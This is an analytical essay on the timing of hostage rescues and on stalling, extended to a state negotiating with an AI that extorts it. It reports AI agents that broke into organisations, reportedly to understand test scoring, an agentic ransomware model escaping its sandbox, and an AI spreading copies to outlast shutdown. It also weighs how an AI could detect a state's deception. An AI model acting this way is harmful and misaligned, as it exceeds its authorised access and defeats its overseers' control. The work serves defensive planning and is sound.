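Let *s*(*t*) be the chance that a rescue launched on day *t* succeeds, and let *H* be the value of what is at stake. The breakdown risk, *r*, is the chance per day that the talks collapse and the captor carries out his threat. Each day of waiting also costs *c*, which includes the hostages' suffering and the rescuers' fatigue. Suppose that a breakdown loses everything. Waiting a little longer then pays as long as

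*s*′(*t*) > *r*·*s*(*t*) + *c*/*H*.

The left side is how fast the chance of a successful rescue is rising. On the right, *r*·*s*(*t*) is the daily chance of losing a rescue that would have worked, and *c*/*H* is the daily cost as a share of what is at stake. The risk of breakdown matters more as the plan improves, because a breakdown would then lose a better chance of success.

If *s*(*t*) = 0.9(1 − e^(−*t*/5)), the chance of success starts at zero, reaches 57 per cent on day 5 and levels off near 90 per cent. On day 4 it is about 50 per cent and rising by 8 points a day. If *c*/*H* is 0.01 and the risk of breakdown is 2 per cent a day (*r* = 0.02), the right side is only 2 points, so the rescuers should wait. If the risk is instead 20 per cent a day (*r* = 0.2), the right side is 11 points, and they should already have gone in.

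The best moment for the rescue is when the two sides are equal, which is about day 9.8 for the lower risk and about day 3.2 for the higher one. At the lower risk, the talks have an 82 per cent chance of lasting that long and the rescue then has a 77 per cent chance of working, which makes 64 per cent overall. At the higher risk, the overall chance is only about 22 per cent, so even the best timing can't make up for a captor who is likely to lose control within days.

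If the captor gains strength faster than the state, *s* falls. The left side is then negative and the right side is at least zero, so delay is never worthwhile while this continues. A rescue with a 60 per cent chance of success today and 55 per cent tomorrow should happen today, or not at all if 60 per cent is too low to try. The rebels in Lima strengthened the residence with mines, but the army's plan improved faster than their defences did.

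The rule compares today with tomorrow, so it can mislead when progress comes in jumps. Suppose that a rescue has a 20 per cent chance of success until a specialist team arrives on day 3, and 70 per cent after that. The chance doesn't improve over the first two days, so following the rule would mean attacking. But if the breakdown risk is 10 per cent a day, waiting for the team gives an overall chance of success of about 52 per cent, or 49 after subtracting for the harm done by waiting. Israel was in roughly this position on the Thursday, when it had no plan worth launching.

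The model also leaves out surrender. If the captor gives up with probability *q* each day and everyone then survives, waiting pays while

*s*′(*t*) + *q*(1 − *s*(*t*)) > *r*·*s*(*t*) + *c*/*H*.

Even when a plan has stopped improving, waiting can be worthwhile if surrender is likely enough. With a breakdown risk of 2 per cent a day and the same daily burden as before, a plan with an 80 per cent chance of working justifies waiting only if the chance of surrender is above 13 per cent a day. If the plan has a 10 per cent chance, a little over 1 per cent a day is enough. Police with a poor plan can therefore have a good reason to be patient even when the talks are going badly. The FBI was arguably in this position at Waco in April, although its tactical team was tired, which made each day of waiting harder to sustain.

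Two of the assumptions are too pessimistic for most sieges. The first is that a breakdown loses everything. In London the gunmen killed a hostage, but soldiers then went in and nearly all the others lived. The second is that the risk is constant. Faure (2015), writing on negotiations with terrorists, places most of the killings in sieges within the first hours. If *r* is 0.2 on the first day and 0.02 from then on, the best moment to attack shifts to day 9.8. The danger of the first day is therefore not a reason to attack on the fourth. But *r* can also rise, for example if the captor hears digging.

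### Longer incidents and concessions

*Terrorism in a Bargaining Framework* (Atkinson, Sandler and Tschirhart, 1987) applied an economic model of two parties dividing something between them to hostage incidents, and added time to it. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) summarises the length of an incident and the final bargain as depending on bargaining costs, how impatient each side is and whether a threat turns out to be a bluff. A government that stalls past a deadline without anyone being harmed has discovered a bluff and has less reason to hurry, while a captor who is running out of food has more.

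Atkinson and colleagues tested their model on incidents from 1968 to 1977. They could use only 122 of the 387 that involved negotiation, because the records of many others stopped before the incident ended. The captors demanded a ransom in 42 of the 122 incidents and received nothing in 20 of those.

In *Hostage Taking*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2009) examined incidents from 1978 to 2005 and found that captors were more likely to win concessions in longer ones, both in kidnappings and in hijackings and sieges. This seems to count against stalling, since one would expect the opposite if time generally weakened captors.

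But this result does not show that an extra day of talks makes a government more likely to give in. In Atkinson and colleagues' model, the same costs and impatience determine both the length of an incident and its outcome. A government that storms the building on the first day concedes nothing, while one that has already decided to free prisoners may need a week to collect them. Longer incidents would then be correlated with concessions even if waiting had changed nobody's mind.

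Gaibulloev and Sandler also counted a negotiation as a success for the captors if they received some of their initial demands, which is different from measuring whether a delay succeeded. A government might gladly grant some demands in exchange for every hostage, and the captors may have asked for less by the time they received anything. Santifort and Sandler (2013), in *Terrorist success in hostage-taking missions*, extended the data to 2010 and found that captors who moderated or replaced their demands won concessions more often. Police negotiators spend much of a siege trying to bring the demands down, so they would be unlikely to call that a defeat.

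The embassy seizures that Jenkins reviewed in 1981 are closer to the police's idea of a siege. The captors made demands in 36 of the 48 cases. Governments fully met the demands in six cases and partly met them in five. In 19 cases the captors got safe passage to another country or walked away, sometimes in place of what they had asked for. Overall, 98 per cent of the hostages came out unharmed.

So the captors often escaped without a raid or a capitulation, and this required no countermeasure. The British government ruled out such an escape in London and therefore needed the soldiers more than many other governments did. We cannot tell from Jenkins's figures how much the waiting contributed. The figures also combine large crowds of militants with small terrorist teams, and violence occurred in only 20 per cent of the cases involving large groups, compared with 42 per cent for small teams.

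### The cost to later hostages

In the model, *H* includes only what is at stake in the present incident. By negotiating, a government may also affect how many hostages other groups take in future. *Negotiating with terrorists* (Arin, Feess and Reich, 2011) looked for this effect in 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries. Governments negotiated in about a third of these incidents, and the captors got at least part of what they wanted in almost half of the negotiated cases.

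Arin and colleagues combined the number of incidents, deaths and hostages into an index for each country and year. A 1 per cent increase in the share of incidents in which the government negotiated went with a 0.72 per cent increase in the index. The same increase in the share in which the captors won something went with a rise of only 0.37 per cent. They concluded that failed negotiations are even worse than successful ones, perhaps because failure leaves terrorists more determined.

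That comparison is misleading, though if it were right it would be a serious objection to stalling, which is a failed negotiation for the captors. Captors won something in only 16 per cent of incidents, so a 1 per cent increase in that share is about half as large a change as a 1 per cent increase in the share negotiated. When the changes are equal in size, the estimated effects are almost the same, at 1.04 for negotiations that won captors something and 0.98 for all negotiations.

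When Arin and colleagues put both shares into one calculation, the successes no longer had a significant effect of their own. This gives some support to the weaker claim that negotiating at all encourages later attacks, whatever the outcome. But the pattern varied by country, with hostage-taking rising after negotiations in Iraq and Lebanon and falling in Colombia.

Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, found that past concessions had the strongest effect on later kidnappings, ahead of deaths and violent endings. But past concessions can also help a government stall. The hijackers at Mogadishu had reason to believe that prisoners were on their way partly because West Germany had freed prisoners two years earlier. A government that has never conceded may attract fewer kidnappers, but it will have more trouble persuading them to wait for a concession.

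### The sieges people remember

Most of the sieges in the table are famous, and sieges usually become famous because of a spectacular rescue or many deaths. A siege that ends when a man surrenders after three hours may be a better example of successful stalling than Entebbe, but it gets only a paragraph in a local newspaper, and nobody declassifies files about it decades later. The opposite bias is also possible, since governments have little reason to publicise stalling that failed.

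Rescues are rarer than their fame suggests. Good Authority's *4 takeaways about the end of the Gaza hostage crisis* (2025), an article on a political science website, compares the Entebbe rescue with Israel's efforts to recover the 251 people whom Hamas and its allies took from Israel in October 2023. Over two years, Israel recovered 155 hostages through concessions. Its army rescued eight and accidentally killed at least six. The captors had spread the hostages among tunnels and houses, so the army could not rescue them all at once, however long it prepared. This fits the condition about a known location, but it does not test stalling, because Israel was fighting a war for most of that time.

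Some of the figures that officials might use to estimate *s* also come from few cases. Jenkins estimates in The Hill that a hostage has about a 25 per cent chance of dying in a rescue attempt. The article gives a count of 30 people rescued and nine killed, which is a death rate of 23 per cent. Two more deaths in one failed raid would have raised that rate to 27 per cent.

Ordinary police work provides far more cases. Neller et al. (2021), in *Situational Predictors of Negotiation and Violence in Hostage and Barricade Incidents*, analysed 7,216 incidents reported to the FBI over 35 years. They looked for early signs of two outcomes: a negotiated ending or surrender, and violence after the start of the incident. These correspond roughly to *q* and *r*. They built a scoring tool for each outcome from one part of the data, and the predictions held up acceptably on three other parts.

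Police forces choose whether to send their reports to the FBI, so these reports aren't a random sample either. They may leave out incidents that ended before anyone negotiated or that embarrassed the department. But they are a much better guide than Entebbe to ordinary incidents, such as a man barricading himself in his home.

Statistical guidance has done badly on the famous cases. *When Sums Go Bad* (Silke, 2001) applied guidelines that economists had drawn from mathematical models of hostage-taking to the Lima siege and to the hijackings of an Air France and an Indian Airlines plane. The guidelines failed to predict how any of the three would end. Silke thought that the economists had identified relevant variables but missed others, and that averaging over many incidents can hide the unusual feature that decides one of them. In Lima, the commandos' chance of success depended on the rebels'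 habit of playing a game together on the ground floor, which no database of sieges would have included.

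## What a state could prepare while talking to an extorting AI

Most of Fuselier's reasons for patience depend on a hostage-taker who gets tired, hungry, sober or attached to his hostages. An AI system probably does none of these things, but his other two reasons could still apply. Officials could find out what kind of system they were talking to and where it was running, and engineers could get water plants or hospitals out of its reach, which is the nearest equivalent to hostages escaping.

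The state would thus gain time almost entirely for its own preparations, and stalling would be pointless if it had none to make. No government seems to have bargained with an AI that was holding anything hostage, so any conclusions about stalling one have to be inferred from the closest evidence: exercises in which officials and analysts imagined losing control of AI systems, a study of extreme ways to stop one, and cyberattacks that AI agents carried out in 2026.

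### Four exercises at RAND

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. The players acted as senior officials on the National Security Council advising the president. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. Three of the runs had a large majority of analysts, and the other had only officials.

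In the first turn of the game, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

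Players in every run discussed who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for opposite responses. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to prepare for further Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help in locking down networks at once. They also looked for steps that made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

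Talking could help a state work out whether a ransom demand comes from an AI or a criminal gang, since either can pose as the other. Police learn from conversation how many captors are in a room, and investigators could similarly examine what the sender knows, how fast it answers and which systems it can really switch off. If they misidentified the sender, officials might spend all the time they had gained preparing against the wrong enemy.

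In the first turn, before they knew who was responsible, players in every run doubted that the government could shut down all the vulnerable machines at once, and they asked about shutting down only the riskiest. They thought the government was bad at this too and would need help from the companies that make and run the machines. Some suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the attacker had already taken over the software. The players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a team that could quickly analyse an AI model, perhaps with help from AI companies. They wanted a channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI. In one run they asked for secure communications, because the AI would probably have got into the ordinary networks they needed to organise all this.

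The players had two hours to think about an alarming story, and the exercise did not test whether any of the measures they wanted would work. But their list is useful for thinking about stalling, because most of the items have to exist before the crisis. A week of talks would give officials time to use a switch already inside a delivery robot, but would not give manufacturers time to install one. The players said that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

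The AI agents in the scenario never communicated with anybody, so the players could not have stalled them. The players had to guess at the agents' goals, and said they would need to understand a rogue AI's motives and psychology better to communicate with it. An extorting AI would be easier to deal with in one respect, because it has to open a channel to make its demands and must want, or at least act as if it wants, something that people can give or refuse.

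### Measures of last resort

The most drastic countermeasures look unreliable. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States might take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect, against an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe. (He also helped write RAND's report on the exercises.)

One option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics an AI runs on. But ordinary buildings would shield some of those electronics, people would lose power grids they depend on, and other nuclear states might think a nuclear war had begun. Another is to shut down the internet, but it has too many routes for anyone to close them all. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.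 The last is to release other AI programs that hunt the rogue system or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work, but they are highly speculative and might themselves escape control.

Extra days would give a government time to tell other nuclear powers what it was about to do and to ask foreign network operators for help, though they would not make an electromagnetic pulse less harmful to hospitals. Vermeer assumed that nobody would have time for this in a crisis, and he argues that coordinating beforehand would make local and less destructive responses possible. If talks with an AI gained a week, diplomats might therefore have more use for the time than engineers would. But the diplomats would struggle to consult a dozen governments without the AI noticing.

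Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as separating networks or cutting power to a data centre, along with attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He thinks these would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy. A state facing extortion would presumably start with them.

The value of time also depends on whether anyone can still regain control. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates incidents where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible", and calls for immediate investment in resilience to limit what an AI could attack in the impossible ones. Stalling might let engineers finish a countermeasure if control can be regained. If it can't, the time would be useful only for protecting people from the AI or reaching a deal that it might keep.

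### Work that fits into the time

Nobody seems to have published figures for how long ordinary countermeasures would take in such a crisis. The times in this table are rough guesses, based partly on how long companies take to recover from ransomware.

| Countermeasure | Likely time | Could the state hide it from an AI inside its networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power to a known data centre | Minutes to hours | Only the planning |
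| Disconnect a water or power plant and run it by hand | Hours to days, if the staff have practised | Until the plant goes offline |
| Fuel generators and move patients | Days | Partly, but it has less need to |
| Restore systems from backups | Days to weeks | Yes, while the backups stay offline |
| Analyse a captured copy of the model | Days to months | Yes, on isolated computers |
| Agree on joint action with other governments | Days to months | Only with secure channels or couriers |
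| Find every copy of the AI | Weeks or longer, if possible at all | Hardly, since the search uses the same networks |
| Build physical switches into robots and vehicles | Years | Too late to matter |

Stalling would help most with work that takes days or weeks. A few extra days could give a hospital time to get its backups working, or investigators time to find where the AI is running. A state that already knows which data centre the AI is using can cut the power within hours, so it hardly needs to talk first, unless it has to cut power to several data centres at once. Replacing a fleet of vehicles takes years, and no negotiator could keep an AI talking that long.

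Keeping the preparations secret would use up some of those days. The Israeli army rehearsed the Entebbe raid out of the hijackers' sight, but an AI that could read a ministry's e-mail might learn of a plan before the engineers did. Officials could meet in person, write on paper and send messages by car, but this is slow. Suppose couriers need a day to deliver the orders, engineers need two days to disconnect a group of power stations, and couriers need another day to bring back confirmation. Talks that gain four days would then leave no time to correct a mistake.

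A state could also hide some of the work among ordinary events, as the British used low-flying aircraft to cover the noise of drilling. Power companies regularly take equipment out of service for maintenance, so one more outage might attract little attention, although forty on the same night would be noticed.

Some preparations do not need to be secret. A hospital that fills its fuel tanks makes its patients safer even if the AI knows. As the AI's threat weakens, it might settle for less, but it would also have a reason to carry out the threat while it still can. Engineers could reduce that danger by preparing every site first and then disconnecting them all together, much as the SAS planned to enter the embassy from several sides at once.

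### Nine days to identify the attackers

An attack in July 2026 provides some real figures on how long people take to work out what AI agents have done. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running its agents in a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, both published that August.

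| Date | What happened | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, publish their findings. | 46 |

The attack had been over for a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. If the agents had sent a ransom demand on 14 July and the investigation had taken as long, officials would have negotiated for six days without knowing whose system they were talking to. A demand would probably have sped up the investigation, but OpenAI had an advantage that a government would lack, because it was testing its own agents.

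Discovery can take longer than that. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Some of those break-ins may have gone unnoticed for weeks or months.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents at Hugging Face and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring worked. A negotiator would have struggled to guess that, let alone offer anything for it. The other 500 or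 so stayed out of the attack, so an agreement with one agent might not have bound the rest.

### A ransom demand without a key

Before bargaining seriously, a state would need to know whether the AI could keep its side of a deal. On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described a ransomware operation, which it named JADEPUFFER, in which the attacker could not have kept a deal. Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that a language model got into a server through a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords there, then attacked a separate server that held a production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

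The model had generated a random key, displayed it once, and never saved or sent it. Clark concluded that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The money might also have gone to a stranger, because the Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example in developers' documentation that the model may have reproduced from its training data. The address belongs to a working wallet, but Sysdig could not tell whether the attackers controlled it. The model claimed in a code comment that it had copied the data elsewhere before deleting it, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

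Sysdig first said a language model had carried out the whole operation. Clark later clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim, as ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports. JADEPUFFER was apparently carrying out its operator's wishes, so it was not an extorting AI. However, an operator who wanted to be paid would presumably have preferred to keep the key. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* also points out that no victim, police force or other security company had confirmed Sysdig's account, and that Sysdig sells protection against such attacks.

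The same contact address soon appeared in a second attack, which used better software. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, found that this time the program locked the encryption key so that whoever held a matching private key could recover it, which means payment might have worked. In their note, the attackers threatened to delete the key if the victim did not make contact within seven days. Within a few weeks, the same operator had made one demand when it could not restore the data and another when it may have been able to, and a victim could not have told them apart by reading the notes.

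It might help a state to ask an extorting AI to return control of one pumping station for an hour, much as ransomware victims routinely ask a gang to decrypt a sample file. The request is reasonable and takes time to arrange. If the AI could not comply, officials would know that no concession would get the other stations back, though they might keep talking to gain time. A successful test would show only that the AI was able to return the other stations, not that it would.

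Officials could not test every promise this way. An AI that has threatened to cause a blackout can keep a promise not to cause one by doing nothing, but officials would learn very little from an hour without a blackout about whether the AI will cause one next month.

### What the AI could do meanwhile

In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the model took 31 seconds to go from a failed login to a working fix. In the second, it spent 5 minutes and 24 seconds writing and revising scripts before it found a way out of its restricted environment. A negotiator who asks for an hour to consult his superiors gives such a system time for more than a hundred 31-second corrections.

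That comparison makes the AI look more powerful than it was. Many of the weaknesses were old, including default passwords and security keys that nobody had changed. According to The Decoder, a fix for the flaw in the first server had been available for over a year. An AI couldn't get into a computer with no connection to anything it could reach, however many times it tried. But where a way in does exist, the AI could search for it much faster than a government could organise a response.

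An extorting AI might use the time to copy itself, and cutting the power to one data centre would then no longer stop it. It would need computers able to run the copies. Vermeer points out that a rogue AI might have to gather these by breaking into scattered machines, while a state could give whole data centres to its own defensive programs. Stolen accounts could help the AI get more computing power. The JADEPUFFER model searched for passwords to cloud services and AI providers, and Clark thinks that an attacker using stolen accounts can run an agent at almost no cost.

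The AI could also take more hostages during the talks. If it had access to one regional water system, for example, it could use the time to get into another. One of the main reasons police can wait during a siege is that surrounded gunmen cannot take more hostages.

Suppose the AI controls 40 pumping stations, and engineers can switch five a day to manual operation. If it gets into two more each day, the engineers will free every station in about 13 days, so stalling for two weeks would be enough. If it gets into six a day, it will control 50 after ten days of skilful negotiation. In that case, freeing the stations that supply hospitals first would still help, but the engineers would do better to stop the AI from reaching new stations, even if that meant shutting down a network that people were using.

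### Which conditions would hold

Five conditions made delay useful in the human cases. An extorting AI would meet some of them more easily than others.

Gaining time helps a state only if its countermeasures improve during the delay. They probably would if the state already had backups, staff who could run plants by hand and a safe way to reach them. Each day would then free more of what the AI was threatening. A state that began the talks without any of these would instead spend the time discovering what it lacked.

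How quickly the harm grows depends on what the AI is holding hostage. If it has only threatened to cut the power, the damage during the talks is mostly fear and expense. Losing access to tax records for a month is a nuisance. If the AI has already cut off a city's water, people will be in danger within days, and the state's situation would be closer to the Beslan siege than to a company restoring its files.

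The AI should also have something to lose by carrying out its threat, and it may have more to lose than one would expect. If it shut down a national grid, it would give up its leverage and might cut off the electricity it runs on. But it could black out one town at a time and keep threatening the rest. Officials also cannot assume that it would fear being switched off as much as most captors fear death, particularly if it had copies elsewhere.

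Hiding the preparations would be difficult but possible. Small groups working on paper, with equipment that has never been online, could probably keep a secret for some days, but a plan involving hundreds of companies and several foreign governments probably could not stay secret for long. Even if the AI noticed the preparations, it might not interpret them correctly.

The delay must also help the AI less than it helps the state, and this condition is the most likely to fail. It would hold if the AI, like a hostage-taker in a surrounded building, were confined to computers that the state had found and could switch off. If the AI were still spreading, the chance of a successful shutdown would fall each day, and in the timing model waiting is never worthwhile while that continues.

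States can make the favourable case more likely before any crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the files that contain what a trained model has learned. An AI that cannot get its weights out of a building cannot make a full copy of itself elsewhere. If officials did not know whether the AI had already copied itself, they would have to use the first hours of the talks to find out. If they found it spreading, they should disconnect what they could that day, even if their plan was unfinished.

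## Whether a capable AI would recognise stalling

While engineers were disconnecting power stations, a negotiator would have to keep the AI talking. That could be hard if the AI realised that the talks were mainly meant to gain time. To counter the tactic, it would have to know that people stall, judge that these officials were stalling and not just slow, and act on that judgement. Current AI systems probably know the tactic well, but experiments suggest that they are unreliable at detecting bad faith and at acting on what they detect.

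### Knowing the tactic

If an AI is trained on large amounts of text, that text almost certainly includes material on stalling. Fuselier's advice on getting past deadlines has been in print since 1981. Historians and journalists have described Entebbe and Mogadishu many times, and security companies openly advise ransomware victims to play for time. The AI could probably explain why a negotiator would start discussing food a few minutes before a deadline.

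But a system can have a tactic in its training data and make little use of it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared the strategies that people and language models use in negotiations. Active listening and sympathetic questions made up 30 per cent of the human strategies and less than 5 per cent of any model's. Books on negotiation often recommend listening, so the idea was almost certainly in the training data. Recognising a tactic may be easier than using one, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that an AI will apply every tactic it can describe.

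Google Cloud reports that ransomware gangs have begun to use AI in negotiations. This AI could learn from past negotiations as well as from books. A gang could give its chatbot years of old chats in which victims ask for sample files, blame absent managers and plead for another week, along with a record of who eventually paid. An extorting AI could find many of the same chats on public websites. A hostage-taker in his first siege has no similar record to help him judge what the police are doing.

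### Detecting lies

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can recognise stalling. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested how AI agents bargaining on a person's behalf respond to tactics such as bluffed final offers and false urgency, but false urgency hurries the other side, which is the opposite of stalling. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios about threats, in which the AI agent receives the threat rather than making it. Most of the relevant evidence is about spotting lies, but a negotiator can stall without lying.

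In the board game Diplomacy, players make private agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so they have many chances to lie. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used games in which players had marked their own lies. It tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, could find the 80 lies in a sample of 1,000 messages. The model also saw the board position and another program's prediction of the sender's moves. It labelled 45.5 per cent of the messages as lies and caught 55 per cent of the real ones, but fewer than one in ten of its accusations were right. Random accusations would have been right almost as often, since 8 per cent of the messages were lies.

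The researchers also built a detector that estimates how much the recipient of a proposal would gain if the sender kept his word, how much the recipient would lose if he didn't, and how much the sender would gain from the deception. It made only one false accusation, but it caught just 19 of the 80 lies. Of the 61 it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal for a move and were lies of other kinds, such as false excuses or pretended loyalty. Stalling would usually belong with these, because a message that the minister is still in a meeting contains no offer for the detector to assess.

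Honest people who hold something back can also look like liars. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf, a party game in which two of the eight players secretly work against the rest. The models were 52 per cent accurate at judging whether statements were deceptive. One honest player, the Seer, learns somebody's role each night and often waits for more evidence before telling the group. The others' average suspicion of the Seer fell from 57 per cent before the Seer told them to about 49 per cent afterwards. Over whole games, they suspected the Seer and another honest player, the Doctor, more than they suspected the werewolves. These figures need some caution because the paper gives the number of statements as 7,320 in one place and 324 in another.

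Other models have made the opposite mistake. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models, playing the bidding game Liar's Poker, calculated probabilities and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), models asked to classify written texts tended to call them truthful. Telling the smaller models to reason step by step reversed this tendency, and larger models were not notably more accurate. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3 became more trusting when given a theory that people believe each other by default, whether or not the messages were true. A theory about looking for checkable details made them more suspicious in four of five sets of messages.

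A model's level of suspicion can depend on its instructions as much as on what the other side says. A negotiator might face an AI that distrusts everything or one that believes everything, and his own skill might have little to do with which. Most of these models were small, or old by the standards of late 2026, and an AI capable of taking over a power grid would presumably be better at recognising stalling.

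### Judging a pattern of behaviour

Stalling usually shows up as a series of missed deadlines, so experiments with long interactions are more relevant than experiments with single messages. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and separately chose what to do. Over many turns, its opponent could compare its announcements with its actions.

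The models did notice patterns. After GPT-5.2 twice announced nuclear moves and didn't carry them out, Claude called it a systematic bluffer. But Claude itself often went further than it had announced, apparently on purpose, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it said, assumed its opponent worked the same way. A stalling government would benefit from this kind of mistake, because the AI would blame missed deadlines on incompetence.

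In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported measurements of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. In one experimental run, it rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. A model that recognises a test has inferred a hidden purpose from small oddities in its situation, and it would have to do something similar to recognise that a negotiation is meant to delay it. But this evidence is indirect. Presumably every case in the experiment was a test, so the figure does not show how often the model would suspect a test where there was none, and the Diplomacy results show how much such false alarms matter.

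### Slow governments

Governments also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons. A state that sincerely wanted to meet an AI's demands might need a minister's signature, a court's permission, a company's engineers and another country's consent. A state that was stalling could name the same obstacles, and all of them might be real. The two states would differ in how hard their officials were trying to overcome the obstacles, which the AI could not see from the messages it received. It would have better evidence if it could read the ministry's e-mail, but officials could move their discussions to paper.

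Officials may not know whether they are stalling, since a sincere offer can turn into a pretence within days, as at Entebbe. An AI that correctly judged a state sincere on the first day would still have to notice when that changed.

Delay can arise even between language models that have no reason to stall. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had models negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times. Delay made the deals less valuable, yet the models took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargainers in a mathematical model. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and the weakest took 2.75, apparently because the stronger models kept looking for better terms.

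If the state let an AI agent negotiate for it, the agent might get stuck. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes agents that fall into "polite loops", rewording an approach that the other side has already rejected. They can also reach a deadlock when the other side insists on something that the agents' rules forbid. The agent politely declines each time and the talks stop moving, which would look much like stalling to the other side.

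The AI might also misjudge how much time has passed. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of models negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. Two copies of a GPT-5.1 model reached a deal in 4 per cent of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32 per cent when they were also told at each turn how much time remained. They almost always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, so they could bargain well enough but did not keep track of the time. This would hardly protect a stalling state, since an AI that controls a power station can check the time.

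### Acting on a suspicion

An AI that suspects the truth may still not act on it. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast something milder than what followed.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models bargained over a car. The deal had ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty, and the researchers told some of the models which ones mattered most to the other side. The models picked this up early and accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better terms. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, it often just gave the buyer what it wanted, and the seller did worse and the buyer better than when neither side knew.

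Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined the internal activity of three models as they played games against opponents with hidden strategies or cards. They used this activity to estimate what each model had inferred about its opponent. In about 95 per cent of one set of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to its own inferences.

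The internal estimates were also usually more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly. An AI may therefore have worked out more than its messages show, so negotiators should be careful about judging its suspicion from them.

These models were bargaining over imaginary cars and playing short games, and a system that had planned an extortion might be much better at acting on its suspicions. But human captors have also had trouble doing this. The rebels in Lima correctly suspected that a tunnel was being dug, yet they kept negotiating for weeks.

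### When suspicion would end the talks

Staying in the talks can be the right choice even for an AI that thinks the state is probably stalling. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose the AI starts with even odds that the state is stalling. Each time a date comes round, a stalling state asks for more time with probability 0.9. A sincere but slow state does so with probability 0.6. By Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, each request multiplies the odds of stalling by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After *n* requests in a row, the AI's suspicion is

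*p* = 1.5^*n* / (1 + 1.5^*n*).

Let *G* be the AI's gain from a real deal, *L* its loss if the state tricks it, and *W* its outside option. Staying is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The AI should stay as long as this is at least *W*, which means as long as

*p* ≤ (*G* − *W*)/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 5, the limit is 0.53 for an AI whose outside option is worth 2, 0.67 if it is worth 0, and 0.87 if it is worth −3.

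| Requests for more time | Suspicion | *W* = 2 | *W* = 0 | *W* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| 1 | 0.60 | Leaves | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | 0.69 | | Leaves | Stays |
| 3 | 0.77 | | | Stays |
| 4 | 0.84 | | | Stays |
| 5 | 0.88 | | | Leaves |

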